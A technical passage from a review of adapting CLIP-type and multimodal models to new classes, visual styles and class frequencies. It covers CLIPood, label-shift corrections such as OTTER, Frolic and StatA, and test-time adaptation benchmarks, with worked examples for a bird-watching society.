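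| Method | Average over ten datasets | Difference from unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp (2022) | 63.88 | −1.27 |
| CoCoOp (2022) | 65.74 | +0.59 |
| MaPLe (2023) | 66.30 | +1.15 |
| ProText, trained on descriptions of ImageNet's classes (2024) | 67.23 | +2.08 |
| CuPL, descriptions of the target classes | 69.29 | +4.14 |

The methods trained on labelled ImageNet pictures therefore gain about a point at best, less than the two text-only methods in the last rows.

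In *Concept-Guided Prompt Learning for Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report larger gains on three datasets that they consider difficult. Their method builds prompts from words for colours, shapes and materials. It reaches 48.96% on textures compared with 45.73% for CoCoOp, 51.25% on satellite images compared with 45.37%, and 70.52% on human actions compared with 68.21%. CoCoOp is a weak baseline in this test, since its average is hardly better than unadapted CLIP's.

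A poor result in this test is hard to interpret because the classes and the domain change together. If the adapted model does badly on satellite images, the cause may be the unfamiliar land-use categories or the view from above. Some of the classes also appear in the adaptation data. For example, the boxer is a class in the pets dataset and one of more than a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

### CLIPood

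Shu and colleagues designed CLIPood for cases where both the classes and the domain are new. It trains the image encoder and freezes the text encoder, so the text prototypes of absent classes do not change. It also modifies ordinary fine-tuning in two ways meant to limit the damage to the image vectors.

#### Margins that depend on the classes

Ordinary cross-entropy treats all wrong names alike. CLIPood instead demands a larger lead over names that are further in meaning from the right one. With $w_k$ for the text prototype of class $k$, $v$ for the image vector and $A$ for the adapted classes, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

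$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot w_y/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A}\exp\big((v\cdot w_k+\lambda\,d_{yk})/\tau\big)},\qquad d_{yk}=1-w_y\cdot w_k$$

Shu and colleagues set $\lambda=0.3$ and $\tau=0.01$. Suppose the prototype for "robin" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "wren" and 0.6 with "teapot". The margins are 0.03 and 0.12, or 3 and 12 logits. The loss treats "robin" as the better match only when it leads "wren" by more than 3 logits and "teapot" by more than 12. A photograph of a robin can therefore stay fairly close to the names of other birds, which should help to preserve the relations between classes that CLIP learned in pretraining. Shu and colleagues report that this kind of margin improved accuracy by 1.2 points on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, when both classes and domain were new.

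#### Averaging over the whole of training

CLIPood also averages the model's weights over all $T$ training steps. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$ and $\theta_0$ those of the original CLIP, the final model is

$$\bar\theta=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t},\qquad \alpha_t\propto\big[u_t(1-u_t)\big]^{\beta-1},\qquad u_t=\frac{t+0.5}{T+1}$$

The coefficients $\alpha_t$ follow a Beta distribution. With the default $\beta=0.5$ they are largest at the two ends, and the first and last tenths of training each receive about 20% of the total weight. The average thus draws heavily on models close to the original CLIP and on models close to the finished one. A running update avoids storing thousands of models. With $S_t=\alpha_0+\dots+\alpha_t$,

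$$\bar\theta_t=\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+\frac{\alpha_t}{S_t}\,\theta_t$$

so the computer needs to keep only one extra copy of the weights.

When Shu and colleagues substituted WiSE-FT, which mixes only the first and last models, accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.5% to 62.7% on new DomainNet styles and from 70.3% to 69.9% on ImageNet's absent classes.

#### Results in each domain

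For the combined test, Shu and colleagues divided the Office-Home and DomainNet classes into two groups. They trained on one group in all domains but one, then tested both groups in the remaining domain, using a single list of all the class names. The table, based on the results in *CLIPood*, also shows how much the gap between the two groups grew.

| Test domain | Adapted, CLIP | Adapted, CLIPood | Absent, CLIP | Absent, CLIPood | Growth of the gap |
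|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, art | 86.8 | 90.1 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 75.5 | 79.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 89.5 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 3.4 |
| Office-Home, photographs | 92.6 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 1.7 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 72.8 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 5.2 |
| DomainNet, infographics | 51.7 | 62.2 | 44.1 | 48.1 | 6.5 |
| DomainNet, paintings | 66.0 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
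| DomainNet, quick drawings | 13.5 | 20.2 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 83.4 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 2.9 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 66.9 | 73.8 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 5.0 |

The gap between adapted and absent classes widened in all ten domains, most of all on infographics. The average gain over zero-shot CLIP was 5.3 points for adapted classes and 1.5 for absent ones. Accuracy on absent classes rose in every domain except DomainNet's photographs, where it hardly changed. Part of the widening may come from a bias towards adapted names on the joint list, but Shu and colleagues don't report the restricted accuracies that would show how much.

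CLIPood beats CoOp in all ten domains when adapted and absent classes are pooled. On absent classes alone, CoOp is ahead in four domains, by at most 0.3 points, so CLIPood's clearest advantage is on the adapted classes.

Naming the style in the prompt may help absent classes about as much as CLIPood's training does. Shu and colleagues used "a photo of a" even for sketches. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024) tests a "domain prior", which tells CLIP the kind of picture without any training. This raised average accuracy over five DomainNet styles from 51.3% to 54.3%, and accuracy on quick drawings from 13.1% to 17.7%. CLIPood's average gain on absent classes in the same five styles was 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because the classes and set-ups differ. The prior also added only half a point on Office-Home. Still, the society should try prompts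 such as "a drawing of a puffin" before it trains anything.

### Rejecting absent classes in a new style

Open-set domain generalisation also changes both classes and domain, but the model only has to label images of absent classes "unknown". The usual measure is the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy at rejecting unknown ones. Some of the datasets have very few classes. VLCS has five, so its open-set version has four known classes and one unknown.

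Prompt learning can make CLIP much worse at recognising absent classes in a new visual domain. *Unknown Prompt, the only Lacuna* (2024) reports averages over art, sketches, photographs and cartoons. Unadapted CLIP reached 95.16% accuracy on known classes and an H-score of 76.77, while CoOp reached 78.77% and 26.87. The H-score fell much more than known-class accuracy, so CoOp must mostly have failed to reject unknown classes.

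N C and colleagues train a prompt for the class "unknown" with generated images. They use GPT-4o to produce names similar to the known classes, and an image generator to draw them in each of the training styles. If the generated images had their own style, the model could learn to reject any unfamiliar style, even when the image shows a known class. The similarity of the names also matters, since the H-score on Office-Home fell from 64.04 to 41.09 when generic images were used instead.

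Their average H-score over five datasets is 75.57 with one labelled image per class, compared with 63.64 for the strongest competitor. But the comparison leaves out zero-shot CLIP with a confidence threshold, which is a strong baseline. In *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report an H-score on Office-Home of 76.1 for this baseline and 77.4 for their own method, which trains CLIP to attend to the same regions when an image's colours and sharpness change. (These figures aren't directly comparable with those of N C and colleagues, because Wang, Gao and colleagues used a CLIP model with smaller image patches and divided the classes differently.) Adaptation helped much more on animals photographed by camera traps at new locations, where the H-score rose from 34.3 to 59.7.

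Learning to reject new classes from unlabelled pictures has a theoretical limit, because an unfamiliar group of images could be a new species or a known one that now looks different. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* proves that when known classes can change in appearance, the conditions that suffice under label shift don't guarantee better-than-chance detection. The paper's own guarantee requires known classes in the new setting to look like something in the training data. Drawings of robins don't meet that condition if all the training images are photographs. A list of class names gives CLIP another source of information, because its text encoder may already connect "robin" with drawings.

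### Controlling which pairs enter training

The original CLIP almost certainly saw drawings of many birds in pretraining, so testing it can't show whether a model would recognise a class in a style where it had never seen that class. To find out, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They started with natural images of every class and added chosen parts of DomainNet's five other styles, keeping the total amount of data similar.

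For each style, the researchers divided the classes into two groups and always tested on the second group in that style. Only the training data changed, so the test was equally hard every time. The list of names included all DomainNet classes. The table gives accuracy on sketches of classes in the second group.

| Training data in addition to natural images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
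| Sketches of the first group | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of the first group | 28.1 |
| Sketches of classes not on the list | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of both groups | 44.3 |

Adding the four other styles improved accuracy by about 9 to 11 points, whatever sketches were in the training data. Kempf and colleagues found the same benefit from diversity with other image encoders and larger base datasets. But when they added the styles one at a time, some helped greatly while others did little or slightly lowered accuracy.

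Surprisingly, training on sketches of the first group didn't help the model recognise sketches of the second. With the four other styles in training, adding the first group's sketches lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%, so the model did slightly worse on unseen pairs of class and style than on a style it had never seen. On clip art, accuracy was nearly the same in the two conditions, at 27.6% and 27.4%.

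Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows a class from the first group. They tested this by replacing those sketches with sketches of classes that were not on the list. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points, to 36.9%. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may account for some of the gain, but the result fits the bias towards adapted classes that fine-tuning produces. Restricted accuracy on the second group would show whether the model could still tell those classes apart.

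#### Features shared between styles

Kempf and colleagues also examined the models' internal features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few more interpretable features. For each class, they counted how many of the most important features were the same in different styles. Compared with training on natural images alone, training on diverse styles increased this overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches.

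Quick drawings were the exception. A model trained with diverse styles and with quick drawings of the first group correctly classified 50.7% of new drawings from that group but only 1.7% of those from the second. Captions that named the style might have separated the drawings from other pictures, so Kempf and colleagues removed the style from every caption. The final image vectors of quick drawings then moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the second group fell to 0.7%.

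The separation was in earlier layers. For each class and style, they identified the neurons with the greatest effect on the prediction, then the neurons that most influenced those. These networks, called circuits, were less alike between quick drawings and other styles (a similarity score of 0.218) than among the other styles (0.268). The model had apparently learned a partly separate way to process quick drawings, which worked only for the classes it had seen drawn that way. However, the difference is modest, and the analysis shows only a correlation. An experiment that forced the model to share more of its processing across styles would be a stronger test.

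### New combinations in microscope images

In *MicroCLIP*, Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with real scientific data. Their model classifies fluorescence microscope images by both the glowing structure inside the cell and the cell line, a laboratory population of cells with a common origin. They fine-tuned both encoders of an existing CLIP model on 2.5 million images, with captions that name the structure and cell line, explain the biology of the pair or describe the individual image.

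| What was new in the test | Names on the list | MicroCLIP | Best general-purpose CLIP-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the images | 59 | 98.46 | 3.34 |
| The pairing of a known structure and a known cell line | 64 | 67.70 | 5.12 |
| The cell line | 59 | 34.07 | 7.63 |
| The complete structure label | 54 | 46.13 | 2.54 |
| The source of the images | 13 | 36.53 | 22.54 |

A new structure label may combine structures that the model already knows, so 46.13% isn't a measure of accuracy on wholly unfamiliar structures.

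Unseen pairs did much better than an unseen cell line, but these results do not necessarily contradict those of Kempf and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Kempf's models only had to name the object, whatever the style. MicroCLIP also has to name the cell line, so a new cell line changes both the look of the image and part of the correct answer. The microscopy tests also use different images and lists, whereas Kempf and colleagues kept the test fixed.

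Each list contains only the names that belong to that test, so the model never has to choose between an unseen pairing and the 2,032 pairings in its training data. Its accuracy could be much lower if it had to choose among all the pairings, seen and unseen. The general-purpose models score too low to show whether some lists are harder than others. In a small trial where the models chose from ten names, GPT-6, OpenAI's general-purpose model, identified 12 of 30 images with familiar pairings and 10 of 30 with unseen ones, while MicroCLIP identified 30 and 27. Since GPT-6 did about equally well on both sets, the unseen pairings are probably not much harder in themselves, though 30 images per set are too few to be sure.

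When Ruan and colleagues increased the microscopy data from a quarter of the collection to all of it, accuracy rose from 60.39% to 66.97% on unseen pairings but fell from 33.05% to 30.05% on new cell lines. In another comparison, reducing the dominance of common pairings raised accuracy on new cell lines from 25.41% to 31.53%.

### Choosing what to collect

If the society can obtain any labelled drawings of seabirds, it should start with those, because training on the same classes and style used in the test gave the best result in the sketch experiment. Having a few drawings of every species would probably help more than having many drawings of only some species.

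If the society has no seabird drawings, drawings of butterflies or mammals may be a better choice than drawings of garden birds. The model could learn from garden-bird drawings that every drawing shows a garden bird, whereas butterflies aren't on the list, so the model can't choose them by mistake. Kempf and colleagues found this effect when training from scratch, so the society should check that it also holds when adapting a large pretrained model. The society should also mix in other styles, such as paintings and prints, and drop any that lower accuracy in a trial.

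If the society cannot label every combination of species and style, it can spread its labels across both. For example, it may have 40 species and three styles, but time to label only 60 of the 120 combinations. Labelling 20 species in every style would leave the other 20 entirely absent. It is probably better to label each species in at least one style, and to include both garden birds and seabirds in every style so that the model cannot use style as a clue to the group. MicroCLIP was more accurate on new pairings than on new cell lines or labels, which gives some support for this plan.

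To test the plan, the society should hold out the finches as before, along with one whole style, such as woodcuts. It can then test four groups of images: finches and other birds, each in familiar styles and in woodcuts. For each group, it should compare the adapted model with unadapted CLIP using a prompt that names the style. If adaptation helps everywhere except on finches in woodcuts, the society should keep the original model for seabirds in unfamiliar styles.

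## Correcting for which classes are present and how often

Zero-shot CLIP does not account for how common each class is in the collection it classifies, and it gives some class names higher scores regardless of the image. This bias exists before any adaptation, unlike the bias towards adapted classes that fine-tuning creates.

### Bias from pretraining

ImageNet has about the same number of test images for each of its 1,000 classes, so an unbiased model's probabilities, averaged over all the images, would be close to 0.001 for every class. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports averages from below 0.0005 to above 0.002 with ViT-B/16. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in CLIP's predictions on photographs of pets, even though the breeds are about equally common.

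Both papers attribute the imbalance to web captions, which mention some things far more often than others. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's probability for class $y$ given picture $x$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, so a class gets a higher probability if it was common in training.

That explanation fits an ordinary classifier better than it fits CLIP. In contrastive training, a common caption is more often the right answer, but it also appears more often among the wrong ones. These two effects would cancel in a perfectly trained model, but they don't fully cancel in real ones. Models also tend to learn frequent concepts better, and a vague name may match too many pictures. The safest interpretation of $p(y)$ is the frequency implied by the model's scores, whatever the cause.

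### The correction for label shift

Let $q(y)$ be the frequency of class $y$ in the pictures the society wants to classify. Under label shift each class looks the same as before, so $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,q(y)}{q(x)}=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

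$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_{k}p(k\mid x)\,q(k)/p(k)}$$

The user multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency $q(y)$ to its old frequency $p(y)$, then renormalises. Adding $\ln q(y)-\ln p(y)$ to each logit has the same effect.

In an invented example, the cliff that the society photographs has equal numbers of guillemots and razorbills, which look similar, but the model's scores imply that guillemots are three times as common.

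| Class | Model's probability | Old frequency | New frequency | Ratio | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemot | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Razorbill | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The prediction changes from guillemot to razorbill. If the old frequencies had also been equal, both ratios would be 1 and the answer would still be guillemot. The society therefore needs to know the old frequencies, $p(y)$, as well as the frequencies on the cliff.

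Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each class appears in CLIP's pretraining data. Even if the captions were public, they would help only partly, because they are free text rather than labels, and "seabirds on a ledge" could describe either species. Caption counts may also differ from the class frequencies implied by CLIP's scores.

Generalised logit adjustment (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) estimates $p(y)$ without counting. It chooses the values that minimise the cross-entropy of the logits $z_y-\ln p(y)$ on labelled images from the task. This can't work for a class without labelled images. If puffin is one of the classes but no image is labelled as one, the loss keeps falling as the estimate of $p(\text{puffin})$ rises, and the corrected model ends up never predicting a puffin.

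### OTTER: sharing out a batch of images

OTTER needs the target frequencies $q(y)$ and a batch of $n$ unlabelled images, but not the old frequencies. It uses optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost:

1. Set the cost of giving image $i$ the name $j$ to $C_{ij}=-\ln p(j\mid x_i)$, using CLIP's probabilities.
2. Give each image a weight of $1/n$ and each class a capacity of $q(j)$.
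3. Find the amounts $\gamma_{ij}$ that minimise $\sum_{ij}\gamma_{ij}C_{ij}$, while using up every image's weight and filling every class exactly.
4. Give each image the name that receives most of its weight.

The paper gives an example with two images, shown here with bird names added. CLIP gives the first image probabilities of 0.6 for guillemot and 0.4 for razorbill, and the second 0.9 and 0.1. Classified separately, both would be labelled guillemots. If the two species are equally common, one image must be labelled a razorbill. Choosing the first as the razorbill gives a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and choosing the second gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so OTTER labels the first a razorbill.

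The old frequencies cancel out because each class has a fixed capacity. Dividing every razorbill probability by $p(\text{razorbill})$ would add the same amount to the cost of every razorbill assignment. Every permitted plan assigns the same total weight to razorbills, so the total cost of each plan changes equally and the same plan still has the lowest total cost.

Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER makes the best possible predictions under label shift if CLIP's probabilities are accurate for the old frequencies. But they assume that the capacities match how often the best classifier *predicts* each class, which can differ from how often the class occurs. Suppose a batch of blurred photographs contains 90% greenfinches and 10% siskins, and nothing in the pictures separates them. The best rule labels them all greenfinches and is wrong 10% of the time. OTTER must label 10% of them siskins,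 and since it can only choose them at random, it is wrong about 18% of the time.

The experiments with ViT-B/16 covered 17 image datasets. The table gives averages calculated from the published results. The last row uses a variant that learns a fixed multiplier for each class from OTTER's predictions, so it can later classify images one at a time.

| Method and target frequencies | Average change from zero-shot CLIP | Datasets improved |
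|---|---|---|
| OTTER, true frequencies | +4.8 | 17 |
| OTTER, frequencies estimated with 10 labelled images per class | −4.0 | 4 |
| Fixed multipliers learned from OTTER, true frequencies | +1.4 | 9 |

The estimates in the second row come from the method of Lipton and colleagues, which compares the classifier's predictions on new images with its pattern of errors on labelled ones. Ten images per class are too few to measure that pattern when there are many classes. On the 397 scene types of SUN397, using the estimates lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 25.6%. On textures, where all classes are equally common, accuracy fell from 39.0% to 31.2% with the estimates but rose from 39.0% to 44.4% when equal frequencies were correctly assumed.

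A wrong frequency also limits the accuracy OTTER can reach, because the method always gives each class the specified share of images. If the society says that half its photographs show puffins and only 30% do, at least 20% of the answers must be wrong. When Shin and colleagues distorted the true frequencies, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the error.

### Frolic: estimating the bias without labels

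Zhu and colleagues estimate the old frequencies from unlabelled images of the task. If the pretraining data really had frequencies $p$, the model's average prediction over those data should be $p$ again. That average combines the average prediction for pictures of guillemots, for pictures of razorbills and so on, each weighted by its old frequency. Since the classes look the same under label shift, the society can measure the separate averages on its own photographs. Their method, Frolic, does this in four steps:

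1. Classify the images and group them by predicted class.
2. Average the model's original probabilities within each group, and make each average a column of a matrix $S$.
3. Solve $\mathbf p=S\mathbf p$ for frequencies that sum to one.
4. Subtract $\ln p(y)$ from each original logit, classify the images again, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

Suppose photographs of guillemots get average probabilities of 0.9 for guillemot and 0.1 for razorbill, and photographs of razorbills get 0.3 and 0.7. Then the old frequencies $p_G$ and $p_R$ satisfy $p_G=0.9\,p_G+0.3\,p_R$, so $p_G=3p_R$ and the frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, as in the earlier example. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off after six rounds.

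Frolic also adds a second classifier, which models the spread of image vectors around each text prototype, and combines its scores with CLIP's. Over ten datasets with ViT-B/16, the bias correction alone raised CLIP's average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.4%, but adding it to the combined classifier raised accuracy only from 70.4% to 71.1%. The combined classifier therefore achieves most of Frolic's six-point gain without the correction, perhaps because the second classifier already removes some of the same bias.

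The groups in step 1 contain mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues grouped by the true labels instead, average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 70.9% to 71.9%. The mistakes could lower accuracy more on classes that CLIP often confuses. For example, if almost every razorbill is put in the guillemot group, neither group's average describes its species.

Frolic assumes that the classes are equally common in use. Zhu and colleagues derive a full correction that subtracts $\ln p(y)$ and adds $\ln q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$ in use, but they leave out $\ln q(y)$ because most benchmarks are roughly balanced. On a cliff with a hundred guillemots for every razorbill, Frolic would give razorbills too much probability even with a perfect estimate of $p$. A society that knows its bird counts can add $\ln q(y)$ itself. A listed species that no image resembles is harder to handle,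 because its group is empty and has no average to put in $S$.

### Updating frequencies as images arrive

OTTER and Frolic work on a collection. A camera that sends photographs one at a time needs an estimate that changes as they come in. Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, a paper from June 2026, use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the labels and updating the frequencies. After each new image, the method takes these steps:

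1. Store CLIP's probabilities for the image. The image itself isn't needed again.
2. Multiply every stored probability by the current estimate of that class's frequency, and renormalise for each image.
3. Average the results over the images so far to get new frequencies, and mix them with a prior guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then use the final frequencies to correct the prediction for the new image.

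The weight on the data in step 3 is $\lambda_t=\lambda_0 t/N$, where $t$ is the number of images so far and $N$ is the total, so the prior guess dominates early on, when a few odd photographs could distort the estimate. But to use this formula, the user must know $N$ in advance, which is awkward for a camera that runs all year.

The method has no estimate of CLIP's pretraining bias. Han and colleagues assume that the old class frequencies are equal. Under that assumption, the standard correction multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency, as step 2 does. But the published formula for the final correction *divides* by the estimated frequency, which lowers the scores of classes that seem common.

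Dividing by estimated class frequency can help on a balanced benchmark. If CLIP predicts guillemots too often, the method overestimates their frequency and lowers their scores, which happens to counter the pretraining bias. On a stream where some classes really are more common, the same formula shifts scores in the wrong direction. If siskins make up 90% of a winter flock of siskins and greenfinches, the correction should multiply the odds of a siskin by nine, but the published formula would divide them by nine.

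The reported results don't show how serious this is, because the images arrived in random order and came mostly from balanced or mildly uneven datasets. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 68.81% to 71.30% on ImageNet and by an average of about 1.5 points over 13 other datasets, with a gain on each. A smaller $\lambda_0$ keeps the estimate nearer to the prior guess, which limits both the damage from a bad estimate and the benefit from a good one. Before using the method on uneven data, the society should check whether its code multiplies or divides.

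### When most listed classes never occur

A society might list all 600 species recorded in its country and then classify photographs from one lake, where only 20 of them live. If OTTER assumed that the species were equally frequent, it would have to spread the photographs evenly over the 600 names, and at least 580 of every 600 answers would be wrong.

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a model or its predictions using the unlabelled images it has to classify. Some test batches contained only 1 to 4 of the listed classes, while others contained more, up to all of them. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets with ViT-B/16. Unadapted CLIP scores 65.2% in every row.

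| Classes present | Images in the batch | Dirichlet | ZLaP | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 64 | 68.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 70.4 |
| 2–10 | 64 | 70.3 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 69.3 |
| 5–25 | 64 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 67.4 |
| 5–25 | 1,000 | 64.4 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| 25–50 | 1,000 | 45.3 | 52.2 | 62.0 | 69.8 |
| 50–100 | 1,000 | 33.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 69.0 |
| All | Whole dataset | 29.5 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

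ZLaP, which spreads labels between similar images, and TransCLIP, which fits a cluster to each class, are less accurate than unadapted CLIP in every row except the last. Dirichlet, by contrast, penalises the number of classes in use, so it does well on small batches with few classes but is less than half as accurate as CLIP when all classes are present. Each method works best under conditions close to those its developers tested.

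Clustering goes wrong because it moves each class's centre to the average of the images it assigns to that class. Suppose the lake has no puffins but the model mistakes three distant ducks for them. The puffin centre then moves towards ducks, and clustering assigns more ducks to it in the next round.

StatA, the method that Zanella and colleagues propose, ties each centre to its text prototype. If class $k$ currently has $n_k$ images with average vector $\bar v_k$, and its text prototype is $w_k$, the new centre is

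$$\mu_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\alpha}\,\bar v_k+\frac{\alpha}{n_k+\alpha}\,w_k$$

With the default $\alpha=1$, a class with no images keeps its text prototype, a class with one image moves halfway, and a class with 99 images moves 99% of the way. The method treats the spread of each cluster similarly. It then reassigns the images using the new clusters, CLIP's original probabilities and the labels of similar images. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. The user doesn't supply class frequencies.

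StatA's average is above CLIP's in every row, but other methods beat it in some tests. On satellite images with batches of 64, it reached 45.0% accuracy in the 5–25 row, compared with 48.3% for CLIP. On ImageNet with 1 to 4 classes present, it reached 72.9%, compared with 79.2% for Dirichlet. A larger $\alpha$ would have added about ten points in a similar test, but choosing it requires some idea of how many classes to expect. When that number is unknown, StatA is the safest of the four.

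Zanella and colleagues also tested streams in which similar images arrive together, as frames of a video do. In the most extreme version, each class appeared in turn and then never again. StatA averaged 69.1%, while three methods designed for streams scored between 64.5% and 66.6%.

### Controlled comparisons

Two studies reran many test-time methods in a shared codebase. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of them. Seven adapt to a stream of images, and the other eight adapt to each image separately, using altered copies of it. TPT, an early single-image method, tunes the prompt to make CLIP's predictions for the copies confident and consistent. With ResNet-50, an older CLIP encoder, TPT raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 55.84% to 57.80%, and none of the newer single-image methods in the same table did better. The best stream method, ECALP,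 reached 59.38%.

The gains shrank when the model had already learned from labelled images. On top of a CoOp prompt trained on ImageNet, TPT added 0.92 points instead of 1.96, and ECALP added 2.28 instead of 3.54. With SigLIP, a newer model, TPT gained 0.23 points on the ten datasets, and the other single-image methods in the comparison scored below the unadapted model.

Higher accuracy also came with less reliable probabilities. Sheng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 5.70% for CLIP, 11.30% with TPT and 32.21% with ECALP, the most accurate method. This matters for label shift because the correction multiplies the model's probabilities by a ratio. If the model is 99% confident that an image shows a guillemot when it should be 70% confident, even a correct ratio will rarely change its answer.

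*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods, including on streams with uneven class frequencies. Most methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP and got worse as images of the same class arrived closer together. StatA and a related method, MOON, improved instead, because they label a batch jointly and so benefit when many of its images belong to a few classes. When the classes arrived one after another, StatA reached 53.51% and MOON 71.02%. The gap suggests that StatA's conservative approach leaves much of the available information unused.

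TPT normally resets its prompt after each image. In the same study, its accuracy without any resets fell below 10% within about 2,000 images, as early mistakes fed into later updates.

In both studies, methods that use a stream do better than single-image methods on datasets of specialised classes, but the size of the advantage differs. Both include OnZeta, which tracks how often it has assigned each label and adjusts its predictions accordingly. OnZeta is also the main competitor in the 2026 paper by Han and colleagues. The table gives OnZeta's gain over zero-shot CLIP, in points, in each of the two studies.

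| Source | Image encoder | Average gain | Gain on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | +1.7 (10 datasets) | +6.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +5.6 (10 datasets) | +15.9 |
| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +0.3 (13 datasets) | −1.1 |

The last two rows use the same size of CLIP model, with almost the same accuracy on EuroSAT before adaptation (42.0% and 41.4%), so the difference must come mainly from how each team ran OnZeta. Han and colleagues report that their method beats OnZeta by a little over one point on average, but that margin means little when OnZeta's own gain varies by five points.

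### Getting frequencies for a real collection

The society should begin by deleting species that can't occur from its list. This is the simplest label-shift correction, since it sets their frequency to zero. The model can then never predict a deleted species, whatever the photograph shows, so a rare visitor should stay on the list with a small frequency.

Next, someone can label a random sample of the photographs to estimate how often each species appears. With 200 of them, the estimate for a species that makes up 10% of the collection has a standard error of about two percentage points. Many rare species won't appear in the sample, but adding one to every species' count before calculating the frequencies keeps their estimates above zero.

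The society can also use the sample to test the correction. It could estimate the frequencies on one half, compare corrected and uncorrected accuracy on the other half, and then swap the halves. It should repeat the check when the season changes, because frequencies that improved accuracy in winter may reduce it in June.

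## Fine-tuning models that write the class name as text

CLIP can only choose among the names that the user supplies. A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, writes its answer as text. The society gives it a photograph and a question such as "What species of bird is this?", with or without a list of options. An image encoder turns the photograph into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the question. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a label $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the probability of writing it for image $x$ and question $q$ is

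$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

There are no text prototypes, and the softmax at each step covers the model's whole vocabulary instead of the listed classes.

### A list that the model can ignore

The society switches from garden birds to seabirds by replacing the list of names in the question, without changing the model's weights. The model can still write a name that isn't on the list, because the list is only an instruction.

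Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They listed all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the question and tested on images from 625 of those classes. Strict scoring counts any answer not on the list as wrong. Their alternative uses a text encoder to replace the answer with the nearest class name, which also makes it possible to score answers when the model isn't given a list.

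| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, nearest name | No list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.40 | 76.40 | 70.92 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86 | 66.74 | 68.74 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14 | 64.31 | 59.23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40 | 52.66 | 62.00 |

Two of the four models did better without the list. All four scored below SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model that scored 84.14%, although part of that gap came from ImageNet's labels. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled the images and accepted any correct class, GPT-4o rose to 82.36% and SigLIP 2 to 87.12%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current leading models perform.

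Many studies give the model only a few options per image, which makes the task easier. With four options, replacing random wrong answers with classes that a strong classifier often confuses with the right one lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%.

### Imitating labels and rewarding them

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ and question $q$, using the loss $-\log p(y\mid x,q)$. If every training question contains the same list of class names, the model can reduce this loss by linking images to names without using the list.

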